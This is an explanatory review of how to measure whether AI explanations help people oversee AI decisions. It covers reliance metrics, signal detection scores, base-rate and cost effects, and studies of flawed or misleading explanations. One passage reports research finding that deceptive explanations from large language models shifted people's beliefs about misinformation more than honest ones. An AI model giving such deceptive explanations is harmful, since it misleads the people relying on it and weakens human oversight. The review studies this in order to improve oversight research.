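Here V is the signals, v is one particular signal, s is a state, a is an action and u is the utility. The inner sum is over states and the outer sum is over signals. Nobody who sees only these signals can score higher on average. The baseline is the ideal reasoner's score with no signals, when it would have to pick the same action every time.

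| Quantity | How to calculate it |
|---|---|
| Theoretical value | Ideal score with the input, minus ideal score with no signals |
| Human-complementary value | Ideal score with the input, minus ideal score from knowing only what people decided without the explanation |
| Behavioural value | People's actual score with the explanation, minus their actual score without it |

Suppose that half of a hospital's patients have pneumonia and every correct diagnosis scores one point. Someone who gave the same diagnosis every time would average 0.50, and an ideal reasoner who saw the scans would average 0.90, so the theoretical value is 0.40. Clinicians who see the AI's diagnosis but no heatmap are right 84% of the time, with equal numbers of false alarms and missed cases. Their decisions already contain most of the useful information, which leaves a human-complementary value of 0.06. If adding the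 heatmap raises their accuracy to 86%, its behavioural value is 0.02, a third of the remaining possible gain.

The human-complementary value depends on how much information people's decisions contain, which isn't quite the same as how accurate they are. If clinicians got every case wrong, an ideal reasoner could reverse their decisions and be right every time.

The theoretical value depends only on the decision, so it is the same for every explanation. Guo and colleagues see this as an advantage because researchers can calculate it before they build anything. If telling the cases apart would hardly improve decisions compared with treating them all the same, no explanation can help much. A pilot group working without explanations can then show how much people already get from the cases.

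### Why an ideal reasoner doesn't need explanations

Guo and colleagues prove that a heatmap does not help an ideal reasoner who already has the scan and the AI's diagnosis. The computer calculates the heatmap from those two things, so the heatmap adds no evidence about the patient. By the same argument, the AI's diagnosis does not help an ideal reasoner who has everything the AI used to make it.

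The proof covers only explanations that are calculated from the input and the answer. If a fact-checking system fetches a document that the user didn't have, even an ideal reasoner could learn from it.

Real people aren't ideal reasoners, and the same paper describes two limitations that an explanation could help with. Someone may perceive the evidence imperfectly, like a clinician who overlooks a faint shadow until the heatmap highlights it. Or someone may understand the evidence but choose badly, perhaps because of time pressure. An explanation can help that person check the AI's answer. For example, if the heatmap highlights a label printed by the scanner, a clinician has good reason to doubt the diagnosis.

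Both of these people already know something about the subject. Someone with no idea how scans relate to disease, or how often the AI is right, could not judge the diagnosis or the heatmap. An explanation would have to give that person direct information, such as the probability that the answer is correct. The paper doesn't test these theoretical descriptions on people, but they suggest that an explanation's value depends on the reader's particular weakness, so a result from crowd workers may not generalize to radiologists.

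### Two old experiments reanalysed

Guo and colleagues applied the framework to the hotel-review experiment and to an experiment by Bansal and colleagues, in which people judged whether reviews of books and beers were positive or negative. The explanations in the second experiment highlighted words. Some explanations supported the AI's preferred answer, some covered both possible answers, some switched between these formats, and some came from human experts.

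| Explanation | Change in accuracy | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| **Hotel reviews: genuine or deceptive** | | |
| Heatmap | +0.10 | 0.07 to 0.13 |
| Similar reviews | +0.08 | 0.04 to 0.11 |
| Random heatmap | +0.07 | 0.03 to 0.10 |
| **Book reviews: positive or negative** | | |
| All four formats | 0.00 to +0.01 | – |
| **Beer reviews: positive or negative** | | |
| All four formats | −0.02 to 0.00 | – |

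Under the framework, one reason for the contrast is how much room for improvement there was in each task. People are bad at spotting fake reviews, and their decisions without explanations captured only about a fifth of the theoretical value. But people can usually tell from a beer review whether the writer liked the beer, so the highlighted words added almost no information that their decisions didn't already reflect. Guo and colleagues say that a pilot without explanations would have predicted this result.

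This is a useful warning about null results, since the beer experiment shows only that highlighting words is useless for people who can already do the task. However, Guo and colleagues made their "prediction" after the results were known, and two experiments are a weak test. The estimates also involve some guesswork. No two reviews are the same, so the researchers had to group similar ones to estimate what an ideal reasoner could learn from them. For the hotel reviews, they also had to recreate the explanations because the original data did not include them.

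### What the random heatmap did

Random heatmaps highlighted ten words chosen by chance, yet in the reanalysis they produced a gain of 0.07, about two-thirds of the gain from real heatmaps. The confidence intervals overlap a good deal, so the true difference could be larger than the estimate, or close to zero.

The likely reason is that people followed the AI more often. Following it was a good idea in this task because the AI was right 87% of the time, while people alone did little better than chance. Lai and Tan report that people followed the AI in 73.4% of cases with a random heatmap and 78.7% with a real one, both significantly more often than with the answer alone.

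A simple calculation shows how far this could explain the gain in accuracy. Suppose people with the real heatmap followed 78.7% of the AI's answers without any regard to whether they were right. They would be correct when they followed a right answer or rejected a wrong one:

0.787 × 0.87 + 0.213 × 0.13 ≈ 0.71

Their actual accuracy was 72.5%, so almost all of the improvement could have come from acceptance bias, a general tendency to accept the AI's answers, and very little from being better able to tell right answers from wrong ones. If the AI had been right only half of the time, people who followed it this indiscriminately would have scored 50%, however often they followed it.

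Lai and Tan took the higher rate for real heatmaps as a sign that people got valuable information from them, beyond a placebo effect. The rate alone can't show that, because a more persuasive heatmap would also raise it, even if it didn't help people spot errors. People with the real heatmap were not significantly more likely to follow right answers than wrong ones. However, each group judged only about 200 reviews on which the AI was wrong, so the experiment could have missed a modest ability to tell right answers from wrong ones.

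Oddly, people with the random heatmap followed right answers significantly more often than wrong ones. This may be chance, or the highlighting may have made people read the reviews more carefully. If it did, the random heatmap wasn't a pure placebo, and comparing against it would understate the total effect of highlighting words.

Other details on the screen had a similar effect. Telling people that the AI was about 87% accurate improved results as much as showing them a heatmap. Even falsely telling them that it was 50% accurate, which is no better than guessing on a yes-or-no question, led to better results than giving no figure. When the researchers added that this meant "correct 5 out of 10 times", the benefit mostly disappeared. People seem to have treated the figure as a recommendation until the researchers explained what it meant.

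The 10-point gain is still real. If a company only wants more correct decisions from people who are much worse at a task than its AI, almost anything that makes them follow the AI will help. But the company could get a bigger gain by letting the AI decide. The gain matters little for human oversight, because overseers are there to catch the AI's mistakes.

### Averages across many experiments

A meta-analysis pools the results of many experiments, which could compensate for their small samples. The best-known one on people working with AI is *When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024), which covers experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023. It includes 370 effect sizes from 106 experiments in 74 papers, though Guo and colleagues incorrectly describe it as a meta-analysis of 370 studies. An effect size is the difference between two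 conditions on a common scale, and an experiment with several conditions or outcomes can contribute more than one.

On average, people with an AI did 0.64 standard deviations better than people alone, but 0.23 standard deviations worse than the better of the person or the AI alone. The result depended strongly on whether the person or the AI was better alone. Vaccaro and colleagues give the example of an experiment that used the same interface for several tasks. On fake hotel reviews, people alone scored 55%, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 69%. On pictures of birds, people alone scored 81%, the AI 73%, and people with the AI 90%. People who are good at a task are probably also better at knowing when to overrule the AI.

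The average loss may not apply to later work. *Confirmation bias* (2025) notes that the meta-analysis found no overall effect among studies from 2022 and 2023.

Whether the AI gave an explanation made no significant difference to either result. Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that researchers may want to focus less on explanations and more on the type of task and how people and AI divide the work. That is a reasonable reading of an average across so many experiments, but the analysis mostly compares experiments that used explanations with other experiments that didn't, and these can differ in many ways. If researchers tended to add explanations to harder tasks, for example, the comparison could hide a real benefit.

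An average near zero can also hide effects that depend on the task. Written explanations helped a great deal with law school admission questions but not with visual puzzles, and the two results would partly cancel out if pooled. Vaccaro and colleagues suspect such interactions exist, for example between explanations and the type of AI, but had too few studies to detect them.

*AutoAnalysis* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2026), a much larger synthesis by the same team, used AI agents to find and analyse experiments on generative AI. As of October 2026, it covered 1,955 effect sizes from 420 papers. As in the earlier synthesis, people and AI together did better than people alone, here by 0.53 standard deviations. They did worse than the better of the two working alone by 0.35, though only 171 of the effect sizes allowed that comparison. Unlike the earlier synthesis, it found larger gains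 over people alone in experiments where the AI gave an explanation.

The new result doesn't overturn the old one, because the gain is over people with no AI and doesn't show that the explanation added anything to the answer. Experiments with explanations may have used better AI systems or more suitable tasks. The researchers tested many characteristics one at a time without correcting for the number of tests, and they treat the results as ideas for future experiments. The automated method can also make errors. When a second AI agent rechecked samples of 30 papers, it agreed with 90% of the decisions based on titles and abstracts and 83% of those based on full papers, where it disagreed because it couldn't open the text. It found no mistakes in the means, standard deviations and sample sizes taken from another 30 papers.

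A meta-analysis could answer the question more directly by pooling only experiments that randomly assigned people to see the AI's answer alone or with an explanation. It would also need to report results separately for cases where the AI was right and cases where it was wrong. Otherwise, a gain like the one from the random heatmap would count as evidence that explanations help.

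## Scoring whether people rely on the AI at the right times

A well-controlled experiment can still mislead if it scores people's decisions badly. The two most obvious scores, how often people agree with the AI and how often their final decision is correct, don't measure how well people spot the AI's errors.

Schoeffer, Jakubik and colleagues (2025), in *AI Reliance and Decision Quality*, use the example of an AI that is right on seven yes-or-no decisions out of ten. Suppose someone accepts seven of its answers and reverses the other three, for an agreement rate of 70%. All ten final decisions are correct if the accepted answers are the seven right ones, but only four are correct if the person accepts the three wrong answers and four of the right ones.

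Accuracy has a different weakness. It can rise just because people accept more of the AI's answers, as the hotel-review experiment suggested. In *When Modalities (Dis)Agree* (2026), adding explanations raised a combined score for accepting right advice and rejecting wrong advice by 2.1 percentage points in one comparison and 3.8 in another. But people rejected wrong advice 40.0% of the time without explanations and 37.7% with them, a difference that could be due to chance. The paper warns against reading the higher score as evidence that explanations helped people tell right advice from wrong.

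Accuracy can even rise while more of the AI's errors get through. *Beyond AI advice* (Berger, Analytis and colleagues, 2026) compared two ways of working on ten datasets, with subjects from skin cancer to deepfake videos. In the usual one, a person sees the AI's answer and then decides. In the other, a person and the AI decide separately, and a second person settles any disagreement. The researchers simulated this second arrangement from decisions people had made without AI. It was about 4.5 percentage points more accurate overall, but about 12 points less accurate on the cases the AI got wrong. The AI was right 77% of the time, so the gain on the cases it got right outweighed the loss on the rest. A hospital that looked only at overall accuracy would choose the arrangement that is worse at catching the AI's mistakes.

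### Overreliance, underreliance and switching

Better scores treat the AI's right and wrong answers separately. Ma, Zhang and colleagues (2024), in *Beyond Recommender*, a study in which 140 people sorted news items with help from an AI, use three common formulas:

Switch fraction = decisions switched to the AI's answer ÷ decisions where the person first disagreed with the AI

Overreliance rate = wrong final decisions when the AI was wrong ÷ all cases where the AI was wrong

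Underreliance rate = wrong final decisions when the AI was right ÷ all cases where the AI was right

The switch fraction requires a two-step design and doesn't distinguish good switches from bad ones. The other two formulas do make that distinction, but Ma's participants chose between three news categories, so someone who rejected the AI's wrong category and picked the other wrong one still counted as overreliant. The rates can also depend on very few cases. When the AI in this study was 90% accurate, overreliance could be measured only on the two of 20 news items that the AI got wrong.

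Schemmer, Kühl and colleagues (2023), in *Appropriate Reliance on AI Advice*, object that such rates don't show what the AI changed. A clinician who would have missed the pneumonia anyway counts the same as one whom the AI talked out of the right diagnosis, and ethically these are very different. Schemmer and colleagues therefore record an initial decision and score only the cases where the person and the AI disagree. *How Performance Pressure Influences AI-Assisted Decision Making* (2024) restates their two scores:

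Relative AI reliance (RAIR) = switches from a wrong answer to the AI's right one ÷ cases where the person was wrong at first and the AI was right

Relative self-reliance (RSR) = right answers kept despite wrong advice ÷ cases where the person was right at first and the AI was wrong

An invented example shows how far these scores can diverge. A clinician decides whether each of 100 patients has pneumonia, first alone and then with an AI that is correct for 80 of them.

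| | AI right (80 patients) | AI wrong (20 patients) |
|---|---|---|
| Agreed with the AI from the start | 60 | 8 |
| Disagreed, then switched to the AI's answer | 10 | 3 |
| Disagreed and kept own answer | 10 | 9 |

The clinician ends up agreeing with the AI on 81 patients and is right about 79, one fewer than the AI alone. The switch fraction is 13/32 (41%). The overreliance rate is 11/20 (55%), and the underreliance rate is 10/80 (12.5%). RAIR is 10/20 (50%), and RSR is 9/12 (75%).

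An RSR of 75% sounds much better than an overreliance rate of 55%, mainly because RSR leaves out the eight patients whom the clinician and the AI both misdiagnosed from the start. Schemmer and colleagues exclude such cases because nobody can tell whether a person who never changed their answer was relying on the AI or on themselves. Excluding them makes sense for measuring the AI's influence, but those eight patients still got the wrong diagnosis, and an explanation that exposed the shared mistake would not raise either of Schemmer's scores. A study of oversight should therefore also report the ordinary overreliance rate.

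Asking for an initial decision has a cost too, because, as Schoeffer and colleagues warn, the first answer can anchor the second.

Researchers also need to report RAIR and RSR together, because a change that improves one can harm the other. In *Evaluating the Influences of Explanation Style on Human-AI Reliance* (2024), explanations that included examples gave a higher RAIR than explanations that only scored features, but a lower RSR than no explanation. Reporting only RAIR could have made the examples look like a success.

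### One name for several measures

Raees and Papangelis searched for experiments published since 2018 that measured whether people relied on an AI appropriately, and found 22 that met their criteria. Of these, 16 reported accuracy, 13 overreliance, 8 underreliance, 10 relative AI reliance (RAIR) and 9 relative self-reliance (RSR). Measuring overreliance without underreliance is risky, because someone who rejects every AI answer gets a perfect overreliance score.

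"Overreliance" can also refer to different calculations. In the appendix to their review, Raees and Papangelis define it as the number of right initial answers that became wrong because of the AI, divided by all initial disagreements. That formula gives the clinician in the example an overreliance rate of 3 out of 32, or 9%, while Ma's formula gives 55% for the same decisions.

The labels for single decisions are also inconsistent. When someone gives a wrong answer, sees the AI's right one and switches to it, one school of researchers calls this "appropriate reliance", another "correct AI reliance", and a third "beneficial over-reliance", according to the review. Raees and Papangelis call for standard definitions. Until those exist, the safest way to compare two studies is to compare their raw counts, if the papers give them.

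### Discrimination and acceptance bias

Overreliance and underreliance rates are hard to interpret when one rises and the other falls. If an explanation makes people accept more right answers but also more wrong ones, they may be judging the answers better or may just be more willing to accept them. Signal detection theory, a framework for decisions under uncertainty, separates these two possibilities.

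The scoring starts from two rates. The hit rate, H, is the share of the AI's right answers that people accept, and the false-alarm rate, F, is the share of its wrong answers that they accept. When there are only two possible answers, F equals the overreliance rate, and H equals 100% minus the underreliance rate.

The theory assumes that each answer makes a stronger or weaker impression of being right, and that people accept it if the impression passes some threshold. Right answers make a stronger impression on average, but the two kinds overlap. Discrimination, written d′, is the distance between the average impressions, measured in standard deviations. Acceptance bias, written c, is the position of the threshold relative to the midpoint between them:

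d′ = z(H) − z(F)

c = −[z(H) + z(F)] / 2

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a normal curve, so z(0.50) is 0, z(0.84) is about 1 and z(0.16) is about −1. A d′ of 0 means people accept wrong answers as readily as right ones. People lean towards accepting answers if c is negative and towards rejecting them if it is positive.

Suppose one overseer accepts 84% of right answers and 50% of wrong ones, while another accepts 50% of right answers and 16% of wrong ones. Both have a d′ of about 1, so they are equally good at telling right answers from wrong ones. They differ in bias, with c about −0.5 for the lenient overseer and +0.5 for the strict one. An explanation that moved the strict overseer to the lenient one's rates would have made that person more willing to accept answers without improving their ability to tell which were right.

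(Some researchers treat the AI's errors as the signal, so that a hit means catching an error. This leaves d′ unchanged but reverses the sign of c.)

Berger and colleagues applied this approach to the cases where people first disagreed with the AI. On average across the ten datasets, people switched to the AI's answer 34% of the time when it was right and 20% of the time when it was wrong. These rates give a d′ of about 0.43 and a c of about +0.63 (calculated here). People were poor at telling when the AI was right and reluctant to change their minds. On average, the AI was more accurate than they were, so accepting more of its advice would have helped.

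The researchers expected explanations to improve discrimination and make people more willing to take advice, but found no clear pattern in either. This is weaker evidence against explanations than it may seem, because some of the 16 conditions they grouped under explanations, from Lai and Tan's hotel-review experiment, showed highlighted words or similar reviews without the AI's answer. Another condition gave the AI's answer and its accuracy but no explanation.

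A low d′ isn't always caused by the explanation or the person. As Schemmer and colleagues point out, if an AI's errors follow no pattern, nobody can pick them out. People then do best by accepting every answer if the AI is better than they are on average, and none if it is worse.

### Science problems that people could not solve

Palod and colleagues designed their entrance-exam experiment to test whether explanations alone could help people recognise wrong answers. Participants who could solve a problem themselves might ignore the explanation, so their good scores would be weak evidence that it helped. The experiment therefore used participants who knew enough science and mathematics to follow an explanation, but mostly not enough to solve the problems.

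The researchers randomly assigned 25 people to each of the five conditions in the table below. Each person judged four right answers and four wrong ones, all from DeepSeek R1, a language model whose reasoning text is public. Half of the problems were the same for everyone, and the researchers drew the rest at random. Participants earned $3 plus 25 cents for each correct judgement.

Palod and colleagues did not report d′ or c, but their published rates are enough to work them out. The table gives the results, calculated here. (H and F differ by up to about a point from the acceptance rates quoted earlier, because the paper contains two slightly different sets.)

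| Shown with the answer | H | F | d′ | c |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0.61 | 0.53 | 0.19 | −0.18 |
| Rationale arguing for the answer | 0.75 | 0.58 | 0.46 | −0.44 |
| Arguments for and against | 0.68 | 0.47 | 0.54 | −0.19 |
| Summary of the reasoning text | 0.65 | 0.52 | 0.32 | −0.21 |
| Full reasoning text | 0.76 | 0.55 | 0.58 | −0.42 |

The table shows that discrimination, people's ability to tell right answers from wrong ones, was about the same with the full reasoning text as with the two-sided arguments. The main difference was in acceptance bias, since people who saw the reasoning text were more inclined to accept whatever the AI had answered. These results don't support the paper's conclusion that only the two-sided arguments really improved discrimination, while reasoning text made people accept answers whether or not they were right.

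Palod and colleagues base their conclusion on the two-sided group being the only one to accept clearly more right answers and clearly fewer wrong ones than the group that saw only the answer. Both changes are desirable, but requiring both combines discrimination and bias in one test, so an explanation can improve discrimination and still fail if it also makes people more lenient. With the full reasoning text, acceptance of right answers was 15 points higher than in the answer-only group, while acceptance of wrong answers was only about two points higher. If the text had persuaded people regardless of correctness, both figures should have risen by similar amounts.

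The paper's own statistical tests also found no clear difference between the two formats. The odds of a correct judgement were almost identical (an odds ratio of 1.01, where 1 means no difference). The odds of accepting a wrong answer were 1.4 times as high with the reasoning text, but the 95% confidence interval ran from 0.90 to 2.19, so the difference could be due to chance.

It isn't certain that either format beat the answer alone. One of the paper's analyses, which allows for differences between people and problems, found significantly higher accuracy with the two-sided arguments than with only the answer (p = 0.032). A simpler comparison of the same two groups put the gain at 7.3 points, with an interval from −2.6 to 17.0. Even if every judgement were independent, each d′ in the table would have a margin of error of nearly 0.4, so the gap between 0.19 and 0.58 could be chance too.

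Some of the participants' ability to tell right AI answers from wrong ones may not have come from the explanations. Participants who said they immediately knew an answer judged the AI correctly 80% of the time when they saw only its answer. On problems that participants said they could not solve, accuracy was 47% with the answer alone, 57% with the two-sided arguments and 59% with the full reasoning text. This comparison is closer to what the researchers wanted to measure, and accuracy is again nearly the same for the two explanation formats.

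The figures in the table also pool everyone's judgements. If some participants accepted almost everything and others very little, the pooled d′ can be lower than that of a typical individual. Calculating d′ for each person avoids this, but each person made only eight judgements. Someone who accepts all four right answers has a hit rate of 1, for which z is infinite. *Socially fluent AI decouples conversational signals from source identity in online interaction* (2026), which measured how well people could tell AI teammates from human ones, uses a standard correction that adds 0.5 to the number of hits and 1 to the number of cases, so 4 out of 4 becomes 4.5 out of 5. With this correction, even a perfect participant in Palod's study would score only about 2.6, and changing a single judgement would change the score a lot.

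d′ also assumes normal curves with equal spread. *Towards a Signal Detection Based Measure for Assessing Information Quality* (2025) uses an alternative, A′, which doesn't assume a particular curve and runs from 0.5 (no discrimination) to 1 (perfect discrimination). If the two measures rank explanations differently, the ranking is probably unreliable.

### How the base rate of error changes the score

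The main measure in Palod's paper is "false trust", the share of accepted answers that are wrong. It is easy to understand, but it depends heavily on the base rate of error. If b is the share of the AI's answers that are wrong, then:

False trust = b·F / [b·F + (1 − b)·H]

The table applies this to people who saw the full reasoning text. It assumes that the share of right answers they accept and the share of wrong answers they accept would both stay the same however often the AI was wrong, although people may become less watchful when errors are rare.

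| Per 1,000 answers | Half are wrong | 5% are wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Wrong answers accepted | 276 | 28 |
| Wrong answers rejected | 224 | 22 |
| Right answers accepted | 380 | 722 |
| Right answers rejected | 120 | 228 |
| Share of accepted answers that are wrong | 42% | 4% |
| Share of rejected answers that are right | 35% | 91% |

False trust falls from 42% to 4%, but people are no better at spotting errors and still accept 55% of the wrong answers. A company could cite the 4% as proof of good oversight, even though the figure would be only 5% with no oversight.

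Accuracy is just as sensitive to how often the AI is wrong. In the experiment, people were 60% accurate with both the reasoning text and the two-sided arguments. If only 5% of the AI's answers were wrong and people behaved the same way, they would be 74% accurate with the reasoning text and 67% accurate with the two-sided arguments, because accepting answers more readily helps when most of them are right. Accepting every answer would make them 95% accurate.

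Ma and colleagues observed a change of this kind. When their AI was 90% accurate, people did best if it recommended a category. When it was 65% accurate, they tended to do best if it set out the evidence for and against each category without recommending one, but this format was clearly better than only one other, in which the AI argued against the person's first choice. The two versions of the experiment used different AI models, and participants knew how accurate theirs was, so the error rate may not fully explain the change. Still, an unrealistic error rate can lead researchers to recommend the wrong design, even if they score accuracy correctly.

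### When some mistakes cost more than others

Both accuracy and d′ treat the two kinds of mistake alike. In medicine, rejecting a right diagnosis may cost an extra scan, while accepting a wrong one may cost a life. Researchers can put this into the score by giving each mistake a cost. If correct decisions cost nothing, the average cost per answer is:

Cost = b·F·(cost of accepting a wrong answer) + (1 − b)·(1 − H)·(cost of rejecting a right answer)

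In Palod's results, the reasoning text led people to accept about eight percentage points more of the right answers than the two-sided arguments did, and also about eight points more of the wrong ones. If half of the answers are wrong, the two-sided arguments are better whenever accepting a wrong answer does more harm than rejecting a right one. If 5% are wrong, there are 19 right answers for every wrong one, so the two-sided arguments are better only if accepting a wrong answer does more than 19 times as much harm as rejecting a right one.

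At that error rate, it may be better not to check the answers at all. If accepting a wrong answer is less than about 10 times as bad as rejecting a right one, the best policy is to accept everything. If it is more than about 27 times as bad, the best policy is to reject everything and do without the AI. Checking answers with the reasoning text is best between ratios of 10 and 19, and checking them with the two-sided arguments is best between 19 and 27. These ranges are narrow because both groups were poor at telling right answers from wrong ones, and they would shift with more data because the sample was small.

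Costs also determine which acceptance bias is best. *Theoretical, Measured and Subjective Responsibility in Aided Decision Making* (2019) describes the ideal threshold as the one that gives the highest expected payoff. For accepting or rejecting an AI's answers, it works out as:

Ideal c = ln(β) / d′, where β = [b / (1 − b)] × [cost of accepting a wrong answer / cost of rejecting a right answer]

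In Palod's experiment, half of the answers were wrong and both kinds of mistake cost participants 25 cents, so β was 1 and the ideal c was 0. All five groups leaned towards accepting, and those who saw the full reasoning text or the one-sided rationale leaned furthest. If errors had been rarer and the payment the same, leaning towards accepting would have been the right strategy. Researchers therefore have to compare c with the ideal value for the task, because a negative c is not a fault in itself.

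Palod and colleagues did allow for one kind of mistake being worse than the other in one of their scores. They combined the hit rate with precision, the share of accepted answers that are right, into an F-score. When the two are weighted equally, the full reasoning text scores higher than the two-sided arguments (0.658 against 0.631). When precision gets more weight, the scores are almost equal, at 0.608 and 0.606 when calculated from the paper's precision and hit rates. (The paper prints 0.589 for the reasoning text, which doesn't match its own formula.) The weight therefore affects the size of the difference, but neither version shows how many rejected right answers are as bad as one accepted wrong answer. Precision also changes with the base rate.

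Before collecting data, researchers should ask the people responsible for the real decision how bad each mistake is, so that nobody can pick weights that favour a preferred explanation. The payments in the experiment should then follow the same ratio. If missing a wrong diagnosis is 20 times as bad as ordering an unnecessary scan, paying participants the same bonus for avoiding either mistake encourages them to treat the two as equally bad.

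## Errors that participants can see for themselves

Even a well-scored study can overstate how well people oversee an AI if the AI's wrong answers are too easy to spot. Suppose an AI wrongly diagnoses pneumonia and its heatmap marks the patient's shoulder. A clinician will probably reject the diagnosis, and the study will count one caught error. But this is weak evidence that the same clinician would catch the error if the heatmap marked a cloudy patch of lung that was really an old scar. If most of the wrong diagnoses in the study come with obviously misplaced heatmaps, error detection will look good even if heatmaps are useless or harmful in harder cases.

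A visible error is a mistake in an answer or explanation that participants can spot from what they see or already know. Visible errors confound studies of explanations because they let people reject wrong answers without understanding how the AI reached them.

### Three ways to catch a wrong answer

Participants can sometimes see that an AI's answer is wrong without using the explanation. A clinician who can see that the lungs are clear doesn't need a heatmap to reject a diagnosis of pneumonia. In *Does Explainable Artificial Intelligence Improve Human Decision-Making?*, Alufaisan and Marusich (2020) found that people could tell an AI's right predictions from its wrong ones to some extent, and that explanations did not significantly affect how well they did so.

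How easily people spot wrong answers depends on which cases the researchers choose. In the bird-identification experiment in *Visual correspondence-based explanations improve AI robustness and human-AI team accuracy* (2022), the wrong answers that fooled the most people involved species that look alike, such as a California gull that the AI called a Western gull. If a researcher replaced the gulls with an owl labelled as a duck, the same people would detect errors much better with the same explanations.

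In other cases the explanation contains a visible mistake, such as the heatmap on the shoulder, or Buçinca's photograph of fries supporting an answer about churros. People who notice the mistake are using the explanation, but only to look for mistakes, which doesn't help when the explanation for a wrong answer looks fine. Danry, Pataranutaporn and colleagues (2025), in *Deceptive Explanations by Large Language Models Lead People to Change their Beliefs*, found that people considered deceptive explanations less credible when the logic was invalid, but that overall, deceptive explanations changed people's beliefs about misinformation more often than honest ones did.

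Finally, people may reject an answer because they have seen the AI make mistakes before, or because the researchers told them after each case whether the AI was right. *Are Visual Explanations Useful?* (Chu, Roy and Andreas, 2020) calls this loss of trust "algorithmic aversion". An explanation that exposes two errors early in a session could make people reject more answers for the rest of it, including wrong answers with convincing explanations. The study would then record more caught errors even if people had become more suspicious but no better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

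Learning about an AI's errors can also make people rely on it more. In *Improving Human-AI Collaboration With Descriptions of AI Behavior*, Cabrera and colleagues (2023) told participants which kinds of cases an AI tended to get wrong. This did not consistently help participants correct those errors, but it made them rely on the AI more in all the other cases. The researchers suggest that the AI seemed more reliable once people knew that its common errors fell into a few predictable groups.

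### Four combinations of answer and explanation

To find out what people are responding to, a study needs both right and wrong answers, and both sound and flawed explanations for each. Kayser, Menzat and colleagues (2024), in *Fool Me Once?*, a study of chest X-rays, name the four combinations:

| | AI's answer is wrong | AI's answer is right |
|---|---|---|
| **Flawed explanation** | Revealing | Confusing |
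| **Sound explanation** | Misleading | Convincing |

A model can give a sound explanation for a wrong answer. Suppose it diagnoses pneumonia from a chest X-ray, and its heatmap marks a real shadow of a kind that often means pneumonia, but in this patient the shadow has another cause. In the confusing combination, a right answer with an unsound explanation, the patient does have pneumonia but the heatmap marks the shoulder.

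If researchers use an AI's answers and explanations without selecting among them, most cases tend to be revealing or convincing, because an AI that gets the diagnosis wrong often gets the evidence wrong too. Kayser and colleagues found a strong correlation between the two. If a sample had only revealing and convincing cases, a participant could get a perfect score by rejecting every answer with a flawed explanation and accepting the rest. That strategy would fail on every misleading or confusing case.

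In *Unraveling the Dilemma of AI Errors*, Pafla, Larson and Hancock (2024) deliberately left out the misleading and confusing combinations. Their 136 online participants each judged eight answers to questions about short texts, and half of the answers were wrong. One question asked what title Genghis Khan received after his death. The AI answered "Founder of the Yuan dynasty", although the text participants saw gave the title as Khagan. Seven groups saw different kinds of explanation, such as highlighted words or a rationale from ChatGPT, and two groups saw none.

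Participants' accuracy depended much more on whether the answer was right than on the kind of explanation. They judged 95% of the right answers correctly, but only 52% of the wrong ones. The nine groups scored between 68% and 81%, with no significant differences between kinds of explanation. The two groups without explanations scored 73% and 79%. With about 15 people in each group, the study could easily have missed moderate differences.

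People also rated explanations as better and more helpful when the answer was right, whatever the format. Flawed explanations never came with right answers, so we can't tell from these ratings whether people were judging the explanation or just whether they agreed with the answer. The highest score came from a group whose heatmaps were rated least helpful. This may be chance, but Pafla and colleagues suspect that the puzzling highlights made people check the answers more thoroughly. If so, people caught errors by reading the text, and the heatmaps helped only because people found them unconvincing.

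### How the mix of errors changes the result

Whether explanations seem to help or hurt can depend on which errors the researcher chooses. Suppose that people without an explanation catch 50% of errors of either kind. People with an explanation catch 80% of the errors that show in it, but only 40% of those that don't, because a sound-looking explanation makes a wrong answer more convincing.

| Share of errors that show in the explanation | Caught with explanation | Caught without explanation |
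|---|---|---|
| Three quarters (in the study) | 70% | 50% |
| One tenth (in real use) | 44% | 50% |

With the explanation, the error detection rate is 0.75 × 80% + 0.25 × 40% = 70% in the study and 0.10 × 80% + 0.90 × 40% = 44% in real use. The explanation raises detection by 20 points in the study and lowers it by six in real use, although people detect each kind of error at the same rate in both. A larger sample, a better control condition or a score such as d′ would not have revealed the problem. The researchers would have had to report the two kinds of error separately.

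### Chest X-rays with separately rated explanations

Kayser and colleagues came close to doing this with 85 medical students and doctors who could read chest X-rays but were not specialist radiologists. Each participant judged 80 scans with the help of an AI's diagnosis. They saw 20 scans with the diagnosis alone, 20 with an added heatmap, 20 with an added written explanation, and 20 with both. The AI was right 70% of the time.

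Three experienced radiologists had already judged whether each diagnosis was right and had separately rated, on a seven-point scale, how correct the information in its explanation was. If the diagnosis was wrong, they rated how well the explanation picked out findings that would have been relevant to that diagnosis. The researchers chose the 80 scans from a pool of 160 so that explanations of every quality were well represented. They told participants that each format came from a different AI, which should have stopped distrust of one format from carrying over to the next.

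Averaged over all scans, accuracy did not differ significantly between the formats. The differences appeared only when the researchers separated the cases:

- When the diagnosis was wrong, participants were 6.2 percentage points less accurate with a written explanation than with a heatmap, and 7.3 points less accurate than with both.
- When the diagnosis was wrong but the written explanation was highly rated, participants were 10.1 points more likely to agree with the AI than if they had seen no explanation.
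- In the revealing and convincing cases, participants who saw both a heatmap and a written explanation were 6.3 points more accurate than with no explanation.
- In the misleading and confusing cases, heatmaps lowered accuracy by 4.9 points.

A study with only revealing and convincing cases would have recommended showing both formats, while one with only misleading and confusing cases would have warned against heatmaps.

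Participants seem to have treated a bad heatmap as a warning. When they correctly rejected a diagnosis, they rated less correct heatmaps as more useful. Ratings of written explanations did not show this pattern, possibly because a misplaced patch of colour is easy to see, while a false statement about a scan can sound as professional as a true one. At the end, participants preferred written explanations, and they estimated that the AI with heatmaps was 17% less accurate than the AI with written explanations, although the two were equally accurate.

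The size of these effects is uncertain. The AI was wrong on only about 24 of the 80 scans, and only some of those had highly rated explanations. The three radiologists agreed only moderately about which diagnoses were right. After the researchers corrected for multiple comparisons, some differences were no longer significant, though showing both formats still helped in the revealing and convincing cases. Scans with good explanations may also be easier to read, which the researchers partly controlled for by dividing the scans without explanations in the same way.

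### Flawed explanations for right answers

An overseer who rejects an answer whenever the explanation looks bad will sometimes reject a correct answer. According to Spitzer, Morrison and colleagues in *Imperfections of XAI*, most research has looked at the effects of wrong answers and neglected those of wrong explanations. The experiments that do cover wrong explanations suggest they can do harm.

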